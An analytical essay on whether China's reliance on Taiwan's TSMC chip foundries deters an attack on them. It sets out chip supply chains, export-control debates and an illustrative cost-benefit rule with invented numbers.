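# Does a Rival's Dependence on Taiwan's Chip Foundries Deter an Attack on Them?

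## The foundries and the choice facing an attacker

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, most of them in Taiwan. It is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. China claims Taiwan and has never renounced using force to take it. A war over the island would threaten the main supply of compute, the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems.

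Some writers argue that this dependence protects the foundries. China needs chips from Taiwan too, so it would lose something it values by attacking. On that view, American export controls, which restrict the sale of chips and chipmaking machines to China, could make an attack more likely, because China has less reason to leave the foundries alone if it no longer gets anything from them. Others answer that governments go to war over territory and status regardless of the effect on their imports, and that selling chips to a rival mostly makes the rival stronger. The disagreement depends partly on how chips are made and what an attack could do to the foundries, and partly on how much chips matter compared with everything else a government considers before a war.

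### How an AI chip gets made

*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes how the chips are designed and made. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of calculations at once. Most designers have no factory that can make the chips, so they send their designs to TSMC.

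In TSMC's factories, called fabs, machines print circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines for it. Each finished wafer is covered in dies, small rectangles that each carry a complete circuit. The industry labels generations of process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and "leading-edge" chips come from the newest processes in production. TSMC has reached 2 nanometres, and the main AI chips of 2025 were made with 3 to 5 nanometre processes.

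A die also needs fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive part of the finished chip. Packaging then joins the memory and dies, and the standard method for AI chips is a TSMC process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, Nvidia's current Blackwell chips have two large dies and eight stacks of memory on a slab of silicon that wires them together. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Wistron then build the packaged chips into racks for data centres.

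According to Epoch AI's figures on chip components, dies are made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. If every fab and packaging line in Taiwan stopped on the same day, chips already packaged could keep reaching customers for about two months, provided they could get off the island. After that, very few new chips would arrive.

For AI, packaging lines may be a tighter bottleneck than fabs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its leading-edge dies. The remaining dies went into phones, computers and other products. If some fabs were lost, some wafers could therefore be moved from phones to AI, but if packaging lines were lost, there would be almost no capacity to move from other uses. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS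 capacity as well, according to Epoch AI's documentation for the same data.

### How much of it runs through TSMC

TSMC's market share depends on which chipmaking processes are counted. Across old and new processes, the company held a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to a figure from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

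Estimates usually put Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at about 90 percent. Epoch AI uses that figure for 3 to 5 nanometre processes in 2025. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, writes that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* gives the same share for Taiwan as a whole. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) puts Taiwan's share at 90 to 92 percent of advanced logic capacity below 10 nanometres, but only roughly a fifth of the world's chips of all kinds, and warns that estimates vary.

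The agreement on 90 percent is a little weaker as evidence than it looks. Epoch AI uses the figure as an input to a calculation rather than deriving it. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, gave the same figure in 2023, before TSMC's American fabs produced anything in volume. The figure is probably no more precise than "roughly nine tenths". The concentration is even greater for AI chips alone. TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The largest exception is China's Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6 percent of the AI chips that the main designers shipped in 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

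Taiwan reached this position by choosing to manufacture chips rather than design them. Klingler-Vidra traces the choice to the 1970s, when officials concluded that the island had neither the money nor the skills to compete with American and Japanese firms across the whole industry. A state research institute licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and trained a generation of engineers on it. In 1987 Morris Chang, who had spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC to make other firms' chips and sell none of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. By the early 1990s the Hsinchu Science Park near Taipei had more than 140 firms and about 30,000 workers, and Taiwanese engineers were returning from the United States to work there.

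Money alone does not reproduce Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and pool of skilled workers. Because of these advantages, the Stimson Center, another American think tank, expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future, despite TSMC's $165 billion investment in Arizona. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the first Arizona fab, on a 4-nanometre process, was raising its output and contributing to profits. Machines were due to start moving into the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and site preparation for a fourth had begun, according to the same report. President Trump attended the groundbreaking for a fifth phase on 5 December 2026. American technology firms still relied heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips at that time, according to a New York Times report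 relayed in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026).

TSMC's Arizona fabs are out of China's reach, but the AI chips they make still depend on packaging in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of mid-2026, all of TSMC's lines for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, were in Taiwan, and every Nvidia Blackwell die made in Arizona was shipped there. Amkor plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC plans to have its own lines there before 2029. Intel is a partial alternative because it makes leading-edge chips in Arizona and runs advanced packaging in New Mexico, where Google has reportedly booked capacity for more than 3 million of its own AI chips in 2028.

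### Seizure, destruction and blockade

Taiwan's fabs and packaging lines are a chokepoint, meaning that many depend on them and cannot quickly replace them. "Attacking" them can mean different things.

Seizure means occupying the island and taking the foundries, if possible in working order. Only seizure offers capture value, meaning the gain from owning the foundries. The size of that gain is doubtful because the foundries need foreign machines, parts and know-how to keep running.

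Destruction means wrecking the plants with missiles or sabotage. An invasion meant to seize the plants can also destroy them, even if no one in Beijing wants that.

In a blockade, the attacker stops ships and aircraft but leaves the buildings standing. This cuts off imports as well as exports, and memory from South Korea and dies from Arizona have to arrive before finished chips can leave. A blockade is also the only form of attack that a government can call off with some chance of getting its own chip supply back.

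Customers abroad would notice little difference between a blockade and an invasion in the first months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, either would halt supply chains and cost the world economy trillions of dollars. The differences matter a great deal to the attacker, because they determine what it gets in return for its own share of that damage.

Deterrence works by changing those expectations, and strategists divide it into two kinds. Under deterrence by punishment, the attacker could still win but expects harm that would outweigh the gains, for instance from sanctions or retaliation. Under deterrence by denial, the attacker expects to fail, for instance because the coast has enough mines and anti-ship missiles to stop a landing.

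Dependence on a foundry is a form of deterrence by punishment, though an unusual one. A threat of sanctions is credible only if governments seem willing to impose them, and an attacker may bet that they aren't. If the fabs stop, however, the attacker loses its supply of chips without any government having to act. The weakness of this deterrent is that the size of the penalty depends on how much the attacker was still getting from Taiwan. It shrinks whenever China gets less from Taiwan, whether because Washington tightens its rules or because Chinese factories learn to do the work.

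The word "denial" also has a second use here. Denial value is what an attacker gains because its rivals lose the supply, so it is a reason to attack, whereas denial in the first sense is a reason not to.

### Where the "silicon shield" comes from

The journalist Craig Addison named this idea the "silicon shield". In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, a newspaper column that preceded his book *Silicon Shield*, Addison (2000) pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. He wrote that an attack would interrupt a large part of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in America, Japan and Europe. He expected the United States to step in, as it had in 1996, when it sent two aircraft carrier groups after China fired test missiles into the Taiwan Strait. He also compared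 the case with the Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its freedom. He concluded that American dependence on Taiwan's factories made military action to protect the island "highly probable".

Domino Theory, an online magazine on Taiwanese affairs, describes two claims that the phrase now covers. One is that China will not invade for fear of losing its own chip supply. The other is that China will not invade because the United States and others, which also need the chips, might fight to protect their supply.

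In his column, Addison makes only the claim about American intervention. He never writes that China needs the chips. He comes closest when he remarks that President Jiang Zemin, an engineer and former minister of electronics, would understand what a strike on a Taiwanese fab would do to the world's computer makers, and that Jiang's son had a stake in a chip project in Shanghai. Hsieh (2019), summarising Addison's book and the later documentary of the same name, attributes to him both the claim about American intervention and the claim about damage to China's own economy. When Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen took up the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, she again stressed the effect on the rest of the world. In Klingler-Vidra's summary, Tsai argued that an invasion would have catastrophic economic consequences everywhere, so Taiwan's allies would have to defend it.

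China's need for Taiwan's chips and its fear of American intervention are easy to confuse as deterrents, but evidence for one does little to support the other. China could hold back for fear of the American navy even if it were indifferent to the chips, or it could need them badly while expecting Washington to stay out. Whether a rival's dependence deters it is a question about China's own need, and American intervention is one of the other risks Beijing has to consider.

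### When an attack pays: an illustration

A simple rule helps to keep these considerations apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers and makes no estimate of anything. Suppose that a government attacks when what it expects to gain exceeds what it expects to lose:

**U + S + D > L + C**

U is the political gain from attacking now rather than waiting. S is capture value, the worth of the foundries to their new owner, and D is denial value, the worth to the attacker of its rivals' loss. L is supply loss, what the attacker loses because the chokepoint stops supplying it, and C is everything else that weighs against attacking, including the loss of soldiers and ships, sanctions, and the risk of war with the United States. All five values are the leaders' own expectations, which may be badly wrong.

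The claim that China's need for the foundries restrains it concerns L, while the claim about American intervention concerns C. American reliance on Taiwan affects both sides of the rule, because it raises C by making intervention more likely and raises D by giving the United States more to lose.

| Case | U | S | D | L | C | Gains | Losses | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
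| China depends on the foundries | 60 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 75 | 100 | No |
| The United States has cut China off | 60 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 70 | 90 | 80 | Yes |
| China depends on them, but a crisis breaks out | 100 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 115 | 100 | Yes |
| China is cut off, but war would cost far more | 60 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 150 | 90 | 160 | No |

The first two rows support the argument that dependence deters an attack. China's political aims and the American navy are the same in both rows, and the cutoff alone turns an attack that loses by 25 points into one that gains by 10.

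The third row shows the sceptics' case, in which a crisis, such as a formal declaration of independence in Taipei, makes waiting much worse for Beijing. U rises to 100, and China attacks even though it needs the chips as much as before. In the last row, a stronger defence or a surer American response raises C to 150. China then does not attack after the cutoff, because attacking would be much worse for it than waiting.

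Dependence changes China's decision only when the decision is close. With the other values as in the first row, attacking is worthwhile for China once U exceeds 85, or once it exceeds 50 after the cutoff. Dependence therefore makes a difference only while U is between 50 and 85. Below 50 China does not attack in either case, and above 85 it attacks in both. If U stays at 60, dependence makes a difference only while C is between 45 and 80. The rule does not show how close the real decision is, and most of the disagreement over chip sales comes from different guesses about that.

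The second row also assumes that the cutoff changes two numbers, and both changes are necessary for the result. If L falls to 10 while D stays at 10, the gains are 75 and the losses 80, so China still loses more than it gains by attacking. Anyone who uses these numbers to call a cutoff dangerous therefore needs to show that China has less to lose and, with separate evidence, that the cutoff makes the rivals' loss more valuable to China. It might, because chips that China cannot buy go to its competitors, who then depend more on Taiwan, and because a country that has fallen behind and cannot buy the chips to catch up may care more about stopping everyone else.

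If China strikes the foundries without occupying Taiwan, S drops out because China captures nothing, and so does most of U, because ruined factories do not bring Taiwan under Beijing's rule. Suppose that 5 points of U remain. While China depends on the foundries, a strike gains it 15 points and loses it 30 in supply, so China would end up worse off even if the strike used no resources and nobody fought back. After a cutoff, a strike gains it 30 points and loses it 10 plus C. China would then come out ahead if C stayed below 20, which would require the United States to respond little to losing nearly all its new AI chips.

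## The case for keeping China dependent on Taiwan

Ben Thompson has made the fullest argument that cutting China off from Taiwan's chips is dangerous. He is an American analyst who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades. He made the argument there in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025) and again in *TSMC Risk* (January 2026). He thinks the United States should want China to need TSMC, so it should let China have the chips while making it harder for China to manufacture its own. Other writers agree with part of his diagnosis but disagree with him about what to sell.

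### How export controls loosened China's tie to TSMC

Thompson attributes China's restraint towards Taiwan so far partly to military strength, which once favoured Taiwan and now favours China, and partly to the deep trade between all three countries. He adds that as long as China needs TSMC's chips, it has "a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone".

Thompson argues that American policy has been weakening China's incentive to keep the peace since before the AI boom. When the United States acted against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, in 2018, he predicted that China would invest more in the precise, low-volume components it had been happy to import. Two years later, the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access to TSMC's chips. Thompson wrote then that both China and the United States needed TSMC and that a war would almost certainly damage it, so cutting China off would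 weaken a reason for peace.

By 2025 Thompson thought the dependence had become lopsided. The American AI industry depended completely on TSMC, while China, though it would still like TSMC's best chips, was getting by with chips from SMIC, its leading foundry, and with unusually efficient AI models such as DeepSeek's. He did not think China had caught up. SMIC was making Huawei's Ascend chips on a 7-nanometre process with an older kind of lithography, and he doubted it could go much further without EUV machines. But he expected China to make up some of the difference with better memory, more data centres and more electricity.

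Jason Hsu, a former member of Taiwan's legislature, had raised a similar worry in Project Syndicate in December 2022, two months after the Biden administration announced its first sweeping controls on chips for China. At the time, TSMC earned 10 to 12 percent of its revenue in China and had a one-year exemption from the new rules. Hsu expected that Washington might one day push the company to give up most of that business. He warned that if American policy cut China off from advanced chips entirely, it could leave China "with nothing to lose by invading".

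Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since an invader would still risk a war with the United States and the loss of much of its foreign trade. Hsu was also warning about a complete cutoff. He asked Washington to be prudent with its controls but did not ask it to drop them, and he accepted that TSMC would have to make sacrifices in its Chinese business.

Jared McKinney, who teaches international security at the US Air War College, argues in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) that each control imposed in peacetime reduces the shock of a wartime cutoff. A country that gets 60 percent of its AI chips from Taiwan would lose that 60 percent if it attacked. If controls had already cut the share to 10 percent, it would lose only 10 percent by attacking. The rest of the loss would no longer deter it, because it would bear that loss whether or not it attacked.

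McKinney thinks that controls are also risky if China fails to find substitutes. China would then remain behind in computing and might see seizing Taiwan's chip industry as the only way to get ahead. To counter that danger, he proposes making sure that an invader could never use the fabs.

McKinney also answers the common objection that China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. He agrees that it did, but asks why China has not invaded in 75 years. He thinks the drawbacks of invading have always outweighed the benefits, and that chips have been one of the factors for the past 25 years. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks chips cannot matter at all, but it doesn't establish how much they matter. McKinney describes the improvement in deterrence from his own proposal as marginal and its practical effect as hard to measure.

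The controls have not cut China off as thoroughly as the argument suggests. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips, so China still relies on Taiwan much more than legal trade suggests. A war would stop new chips from arriving, though those already in China would keep working. The shift that Thompson and McKinney describe is therefore incomplete, and China still has a good deal of supply to lose.

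### Why an American lead could make the foundries a target

Even a country with little to lose needs a reason to attack, and Thompson argues that AI could give China one. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he says, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

Thompson makes this point against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent supporter of the controls. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison seriously, since the United States was militarily dominant during its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons, before the Soviet Union got them too. But a monopoly on advanced AI would depend on factories within easy range of Chinese missiles, and China could destroy them without landing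 troops. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in March, Thompson thinks Amodei has hardly addressed this danger beyond remarking that a war over Taiwan would slow the adoption of AI.

Thompson thinks that waiting has suited Beijing because its advantages, especially in manufacturing and military strength, grow each year. If the United States were about to develop militarily decisive AI while China had no access to the chips, waiting would instead hurt Beijing, and it would be more prudent to act early. He therefore thinks controls are more dangerous if they succeed in holding back Chinese AI than if they fail.

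Thompson had earlier made a related point about the older, cheaper chips that TSMC also makes in large numbers for cars and household appliances. American firms have little reason to build new plants for these chips while TSMC exists. As China learns to make them itself, it would lose less if TSMC's plants were destroyed, while the United States would lose these basic chips as well as its most advanced ones.

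Beijing would see a missile strike on TSMC as its best move only if it believed that an American lead in AI would be decisive, and believed this early enough to act. It would also have to expect that losing TSMC would stop the United States, even though the United States would keep the chips it already had, and that China could survive the American response. Thompson argues that the danger of a strike follows if the American lead is large enough, but he doesn't estimate the probability of any of this.

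In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examine how Beijing might come to such a belief. They admit that outsiders can hardly tell what China's leaders think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Xi Jinping may not think AGI is close, but rapid progress in American laboratories, continued controls, or talk in Washington of winning a race could change his mind. If Chinese leaders then decided that their own approach was too slow to keep up, they might look for ways to slow the United States down, much as Washington has tried to slow China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare-earth metals and magnets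 as a sign that it is more willing to hit American supply chains than it used to be.

In August 2025 they also thought it unlikely that the United States would gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, because chips from TSMC's Arizona fabs still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Plans for packaging lines in Arizona in 2028 and 2029 are consistent with that estimate. Once Arizona can make finished chips in large numbers, a war over Taiwan would do less harm to American AI, so a Chinese leader who wanted to do that harm would have to act before then.

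Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear that Beijing could come to see an attack as a way to both take Taiwan and level the competition in AI.

A temporary opportunity matters only to a government that already wants to use it. If the loss of TSMC would be a minor bonus for Beijing, China can let the chance pass, and the years before 2030 are no more dangerous than others. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick more or less accept this. They write repeatedly that politics will be the main factor in China's decision, and they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness after a series of corruption scandals. They also think Beijing may regard the excitement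 over AGI as overblown, since it seems to be putting much of its effort into practical uses of AI such as robotics.

They warn of a danger but do not endorse Thompson's remedy or recommend selling China more chips. They describe China's shortage of compute as a real constraint on its AI companies, which is what supporters of export controls hope for. Someone could accept everything they write about the danger and still conclude that the United States should defend Taiwan better, or finish the Arizona plants faster, while keeping the controls in place. They close with the worry that Taiwan becomes a more tempting target the more Washington and Beijing both treat AI as decisive.

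### What to sell and what to withhold

Thompson proposes that Washington let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. Washington would also close the loopholes in the ban on selling chipmaking machines to China and spend heavily on fabs at home.

The restored access is meant to rebuild China's reliance on Taiwan. Thompson expects that Huawei would choose TSMC if it could, because TSMC's chips are better than SMIC's and the gap is growing, though Huawei's founder may have told Xi that the company needs no outside chipmaker. Huawei would still give SMIC some work, but less of it and with less urgency. Sales of Nvidia chips would also have a commercial benefit, because they would keep Chinese developers writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, whereas a ban gives them a strong reason to build up Huawei's alternative.

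The ban on machines would keep China from becoming self-sufficient in the meantime. If SMIC couldn't buy the machines, Chinese firms would need TSMC for longer. Thompson thinks the existing restrictions have mostly failed, because American toolmakers earn a lot in China and the rules give them generous exceptions.

In the United States, he would subsidise plants for older chips and pay part of the cost of Nvidia chips made in Intel's factories. That would take years, and he says the country will have to accept China's access to TSMC until it has enough capacity of its own.

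He acknowledges that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", which the Biden administration's controls were designed to prevent, but argues that DeepSeek's success already casts doubt on whether anyone can keep China out of advanced AI. He also admits that a tighter ban on chipmaking machines might push China to develop its own toolmakers, and he introduces the package as ideas he finds partly distasteful and even dangerous. Soon afterwards, in a summary on Stratechery's *Trade* page, he conceded that ending the chip ban might be a mistake and said he hoped those who wanted more controls would see that they could be wrong too.

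By March 2026 Thompson seems to have narrowed the offer. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, he wanted to let China buy chips a generation or two behind the best, and still wanted to let Chinese companies manufacture at TSMC. Older chips would give China less of a boost, but they would probably also tie it less closely to Taiwan, because they are the ones Huawei and SMIC can most easily replace. In this version, China's dependence would therefore come mainly from access to TSMC's production lines, which is also the part of the offer that would help Huawei most.

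Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, also wants China to go on importing chips, but he would tighten controls to achieve this. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, his 2023 chapter published by the Hoover Institution, describes what he calls a "jet-engine strategy", which restricts tools and subsystems and mostly leaves finished chips alone. The name presumably comes from China's practice of building airliners around foreign engines.

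The strategy works through several layers of suppliers. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and AMEC sell etching and coating machines to Chinese fabs. They were growing quickly, and NAURA, the largest, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021. But their machines contained power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from American, Japanese and European firms. Losing those parts would make it harder for the toolmakers to build advanced machines, leave the fabs with fewer machines, and force China to keep buying chips from abroad. Pottinger would also restrict machines for making older chips, down to the 28-nanometre generation. He suggests the Netherlands could do some of this quietly by having ASML serve its customers outside China first.

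Pottinger compares chips with oil. He wants chips to keep flowing to China, except for use in its missiles, supercomputers and surveillance systems, but he doesn't want China to become like OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, and gain the power to cut off everyone else. He hopes that a China which still depends on foreign chips will be less confident that it could endure the shortages of a war over Taiwan.

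Thompson and Pottinger therefore agree on restricting machines but disagree on AI chips. Pottinger builds on the October 2022 controls, would lengthen the blacklist that already includes Huawei, and wants Taiwan to help enforce it, so Huawei would have little access to TSMC under his plan. Both plans depend on China being unable to replace the machines and parts it loses. The evidence on whether it can is mixed and needs separate treatment.

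Pottinger makes modest claims for his strategy. He expects it to cost American and allied firms a lot of money and perhaps to slow the whole industry's progress. He writes that export controls usually delay an adversary but seldom stop it, and that these would need the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate. He thinks chips are unlikely to be a main factor in Beijing's decision on Taiwan, and writes that if the silicon shield exists, "Beijing does not yet fear it".

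American policy has moved towards Thompson's position but may now be moving away again. In January 2026 Thompson welcomed the Trump administration's move to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. In November Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for such sales, left his post as Nvidia's chief executive amid an investigation into his conduct. Patel and colleagues expect restrictions on China to tighten much faster without him. They think a bill like the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which has already passed the House of Representatives, will now move forward. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) also reported that policy might become stricter.

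### How each proposal would change the decision to attack

Under the decision rule, China attacks when U + S + D exceeds L + C. The table starts from the earlier case in which the United States has cut China off. The political gain U stays at 60, and the other terms change to fit each proposal. The numbers are still invented, so the direction in which each term moves matters more than the totals.

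| Policy | S (capture value) | D (denial value) | L (supply loss) | C (other costs) | Gains | Losses | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China stays cut off | 5 | 25 | 10 | 70 | 90 | 80 | Yes |
| Thompson: China gets TSMC's chips again | 5 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 75 | 100 | No |
| Pottinger: China cannot replace imported chips | 5 | 25 | 25 | 70 | 90 | 95 | No |
| McKinney: no invader can use the fabs | 0 | 25 | 10 | 70 | 85 | 80 | Yes |
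| American fabs replace Taiwan's | 5 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 75 | 80 | No |

Thompson's plan has the largest effect because it both raises L and lowers D. China has more to lose, and it gains less from wrecking an American lead when it has the same chips. But the plan could also lower C if better AI strengthened China's armed forces and reduced their losses in a war. With these numbers, C would have to fall from 70 to below 45 before an attack was worthwhile for China again.

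Pottinger's strategy raises L but leaves China behind in AI, so D stays high. If falling further behind made Beijing more eager to stop the Americans and pushed D above 30, Beijing would gain from an attack despite the larger supply loss. McKinney's proposal only removes S, which is already small here. The proposal would matter more if Beijing expected to gain a lot from the fabs.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't propose a policy for the table. They argue that D could rise suddenly if Beijing became convinced that it was losing for good, and that it will then fall as the Arizona plants grow. An attacker who cares about D would want to attack when D is near its peak.

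L also depends on what Beijing expects to happen if it stays at peace. Chips that Washington might ban again next year are not worth much as a reason for restraint. Suppose that Beijing gives a probability p that renewed sales will last, and otherwise expects to end up back in the first row. Then L is 10 + 20p and D is 25 − 15p, and an attack pays when

**90 − 15p > 80 + 20p**

which is true when p is below about 0.29. On these numbers, Thompson's plan would work even if Beijing thought that the sales would probably not last, as long as it gave them about a three in ten chance. Recent history makes even that hard to take for granted. In 2025 Washington restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and later the same year President Trump planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for a share of the money. Stratechery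 called the payment plan dubious but thought that policy was heading in the right direction. The H200 decision followed within months, and then came the renewed pressure for restrictions in November 2026.

Moving production to America has a different weakness, because it may lower C along with D. Thompson grants some truth to President Trump's complaint that Taiwan sees TSMC as leverage to guarantee an American defence, and Hsu warned in 2022 that Taiwan would lose its shield if TSMC built too many plants abroad. In the last row of the table, an attack becomes worthwhile again once C drops below 65, so the new fabs would make Taiwan less safe if they made the United States even slightly less willing to fight.

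## The case against relying on dependence

Even Pottinger, who wants China to keep importing chips, doubts that they will weigh heavily in Beijing's decision on whether to attack Taiwan. Critics think such a small deterrent benefit does not justify supplying a rival, and some doubt that there is any benefit.

### Would China attack whatever the cost?

The 2023 CFR analysis is by David Sacks, a fellow at the think tank (not the investor of the same name who became President Trump's AI adviser). He accepts that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "brake" on hostilities because it makes a war more expensive for China. But he thinks China wants the island as much as ever. In his view, China's leaders care most about keeping future unification possible. A formal declaration of independence by Taipei would threaten that, and he writes that China would then "almost certainly attack regardless of the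 economic fallout".

But a formal declaration is an extreme case that Taiwan's government can avoid. Sacks says less about ordinary years, when Beijing chooses between attacking and waiting and a deterrent would matter most. Beijing might also lose patience without any declaration. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Taiwan's public increasingly rejects unification, so a government willing to negotiate it is less likely. If China's leaders decided that peaceful unification had become impossible, they would have much less reason to wait.

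In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, McCallion (2022) argues that chips are a weak reason for China either to invade Taiwan or to refrain from invading. He wrote the paper for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. Chips are a weak reason to invade, he argues, because an occupier would lose the foreign machines and materials that the fabs need. They are also a weak reason not to invade. If the loss of Taiwan's chips is enough to stop China, he argues, it will probably wait until it can make its own and then consider attacking. If China is willing to fight the United States over Taiwan, it has already accepted far greater losses, and he sees no reason to think that chips would stop it.

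McCallion takes his estimates of those losses from other researchers. An industry study found that a year without Taiwan's foundries could cost the world's makers of electronic devices $490 billion in revenue. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent. In 2022, a quarter of China's economy was more than $4 trillion. The industry study dates from 2021, before AI companies began buying chips on today's scale, so a shutdown would now cost more. Only part of that cost would fall on China.

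McCallion's dilemma is weaker than it looks. If China waits until it can make its own chips, dependence has deterred it in the meantime. Thompson and Pottinger want to lengthen that wait by withholding chipmaking machines. McCallion also overlooks that losses add up. In the earlier illustration, a China that depends on the foundries expects to gain 75 points from an attack and to lose 70 in soldiers, sanctions and the risk of war with the United States. If those were its only losses, it would attack. Losing 10 more points from the disruption to its chip supply would bring the total to 80 and deter it, even though the other losses, seven times as large, would not deter it on their own.

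So chips can change a decision without being anyone's main motive, but only if the decision is close. Dependence is probably better at deterring an attack that Beijing considers optional than one it feels forced to make, as in the crisis Sacks describes.

McCallion writes in a footnote that Taipei's belief in the silicon shield has probably contributed to its low defence spending. If he is right, Taiwan has been giving up some of the deterrence it could get from mines and missiles. But he doesn't want an American military build-up, because China might attack before it was complete. He would rather ease tensions with Beijing while the United States and its allies build fabs elsewhere.

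### Selling chips to a rival

Even if China's need for chips deters it a little, selling it chips makes it stronger. In January 2026 Dario Amodei called the plan to sell Nvidia's H200 processors to China a blunder with "incredible national security implications", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, Amodei argues that selling American chips to China is especially dangerous now because it would relieve China's shortage when chips matter most. He regards chips and chipmaking machines as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. Within those years, he expects someone to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a vast number of AI systems that outperform human experts.

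Amodei thinks that whoever leads at that point could pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He fears that the Chinese government would use such a lead for mass surveillance at home and swarms of autonomous drones abroad. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would protect other countries, since AI might help an attacker find submarines or disable warning satellites. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but much of his case depends on AI becoming powerful enough to decide wars within a few years.

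Supporters of selling AI chips to China often argue that the sales will make China dependent on American technology. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published in 2025, disputes this by comparing chips with electricity generators. Unlike a utility company, which can cut off a customer at any time, the maker of a generator has no control over the machine after selling it. Chips likewise keep running whatever software their owner wants, alongside chips from other makers.

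American companies have moved away from Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. Anthropic has shifted most of its computing to other hardware, including Amazon's and Google's, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Just Security expects Chinese laboratories to do the same, because their government wants them to. DeepSeek was already adapting its models to run on Chinese chips, though it still trained them on American ones, and Huawei was investing in ways to make CUDA work with other chips.

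The American examples are better evidence about reducing dependence on Nvidia than about reducing dependence on Taiwan. Anthropic and Google reduced their reliance on Nvidia without becoming much less dependent on TSMC, which also makes the chips they use instead. A Chinese laboratory that switched to Huawei's chips, made by SMIC, would no longer depend on either Nvidia or TSMC. How soon that switch becomes practical depends on how many good chips SMIC can produce.

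The comparison with generators is more damaging to Thompson's plan, because each year of sales would leave China with a larger stock of chips to use during a war. Just Security favors renting computing power to foreign customers over the internet, or selling them AI models and applications, because American companies keep some influence over a service. That would give the United States more leverage over China, but, like sanctions, it would work only if Washington decided to use it.

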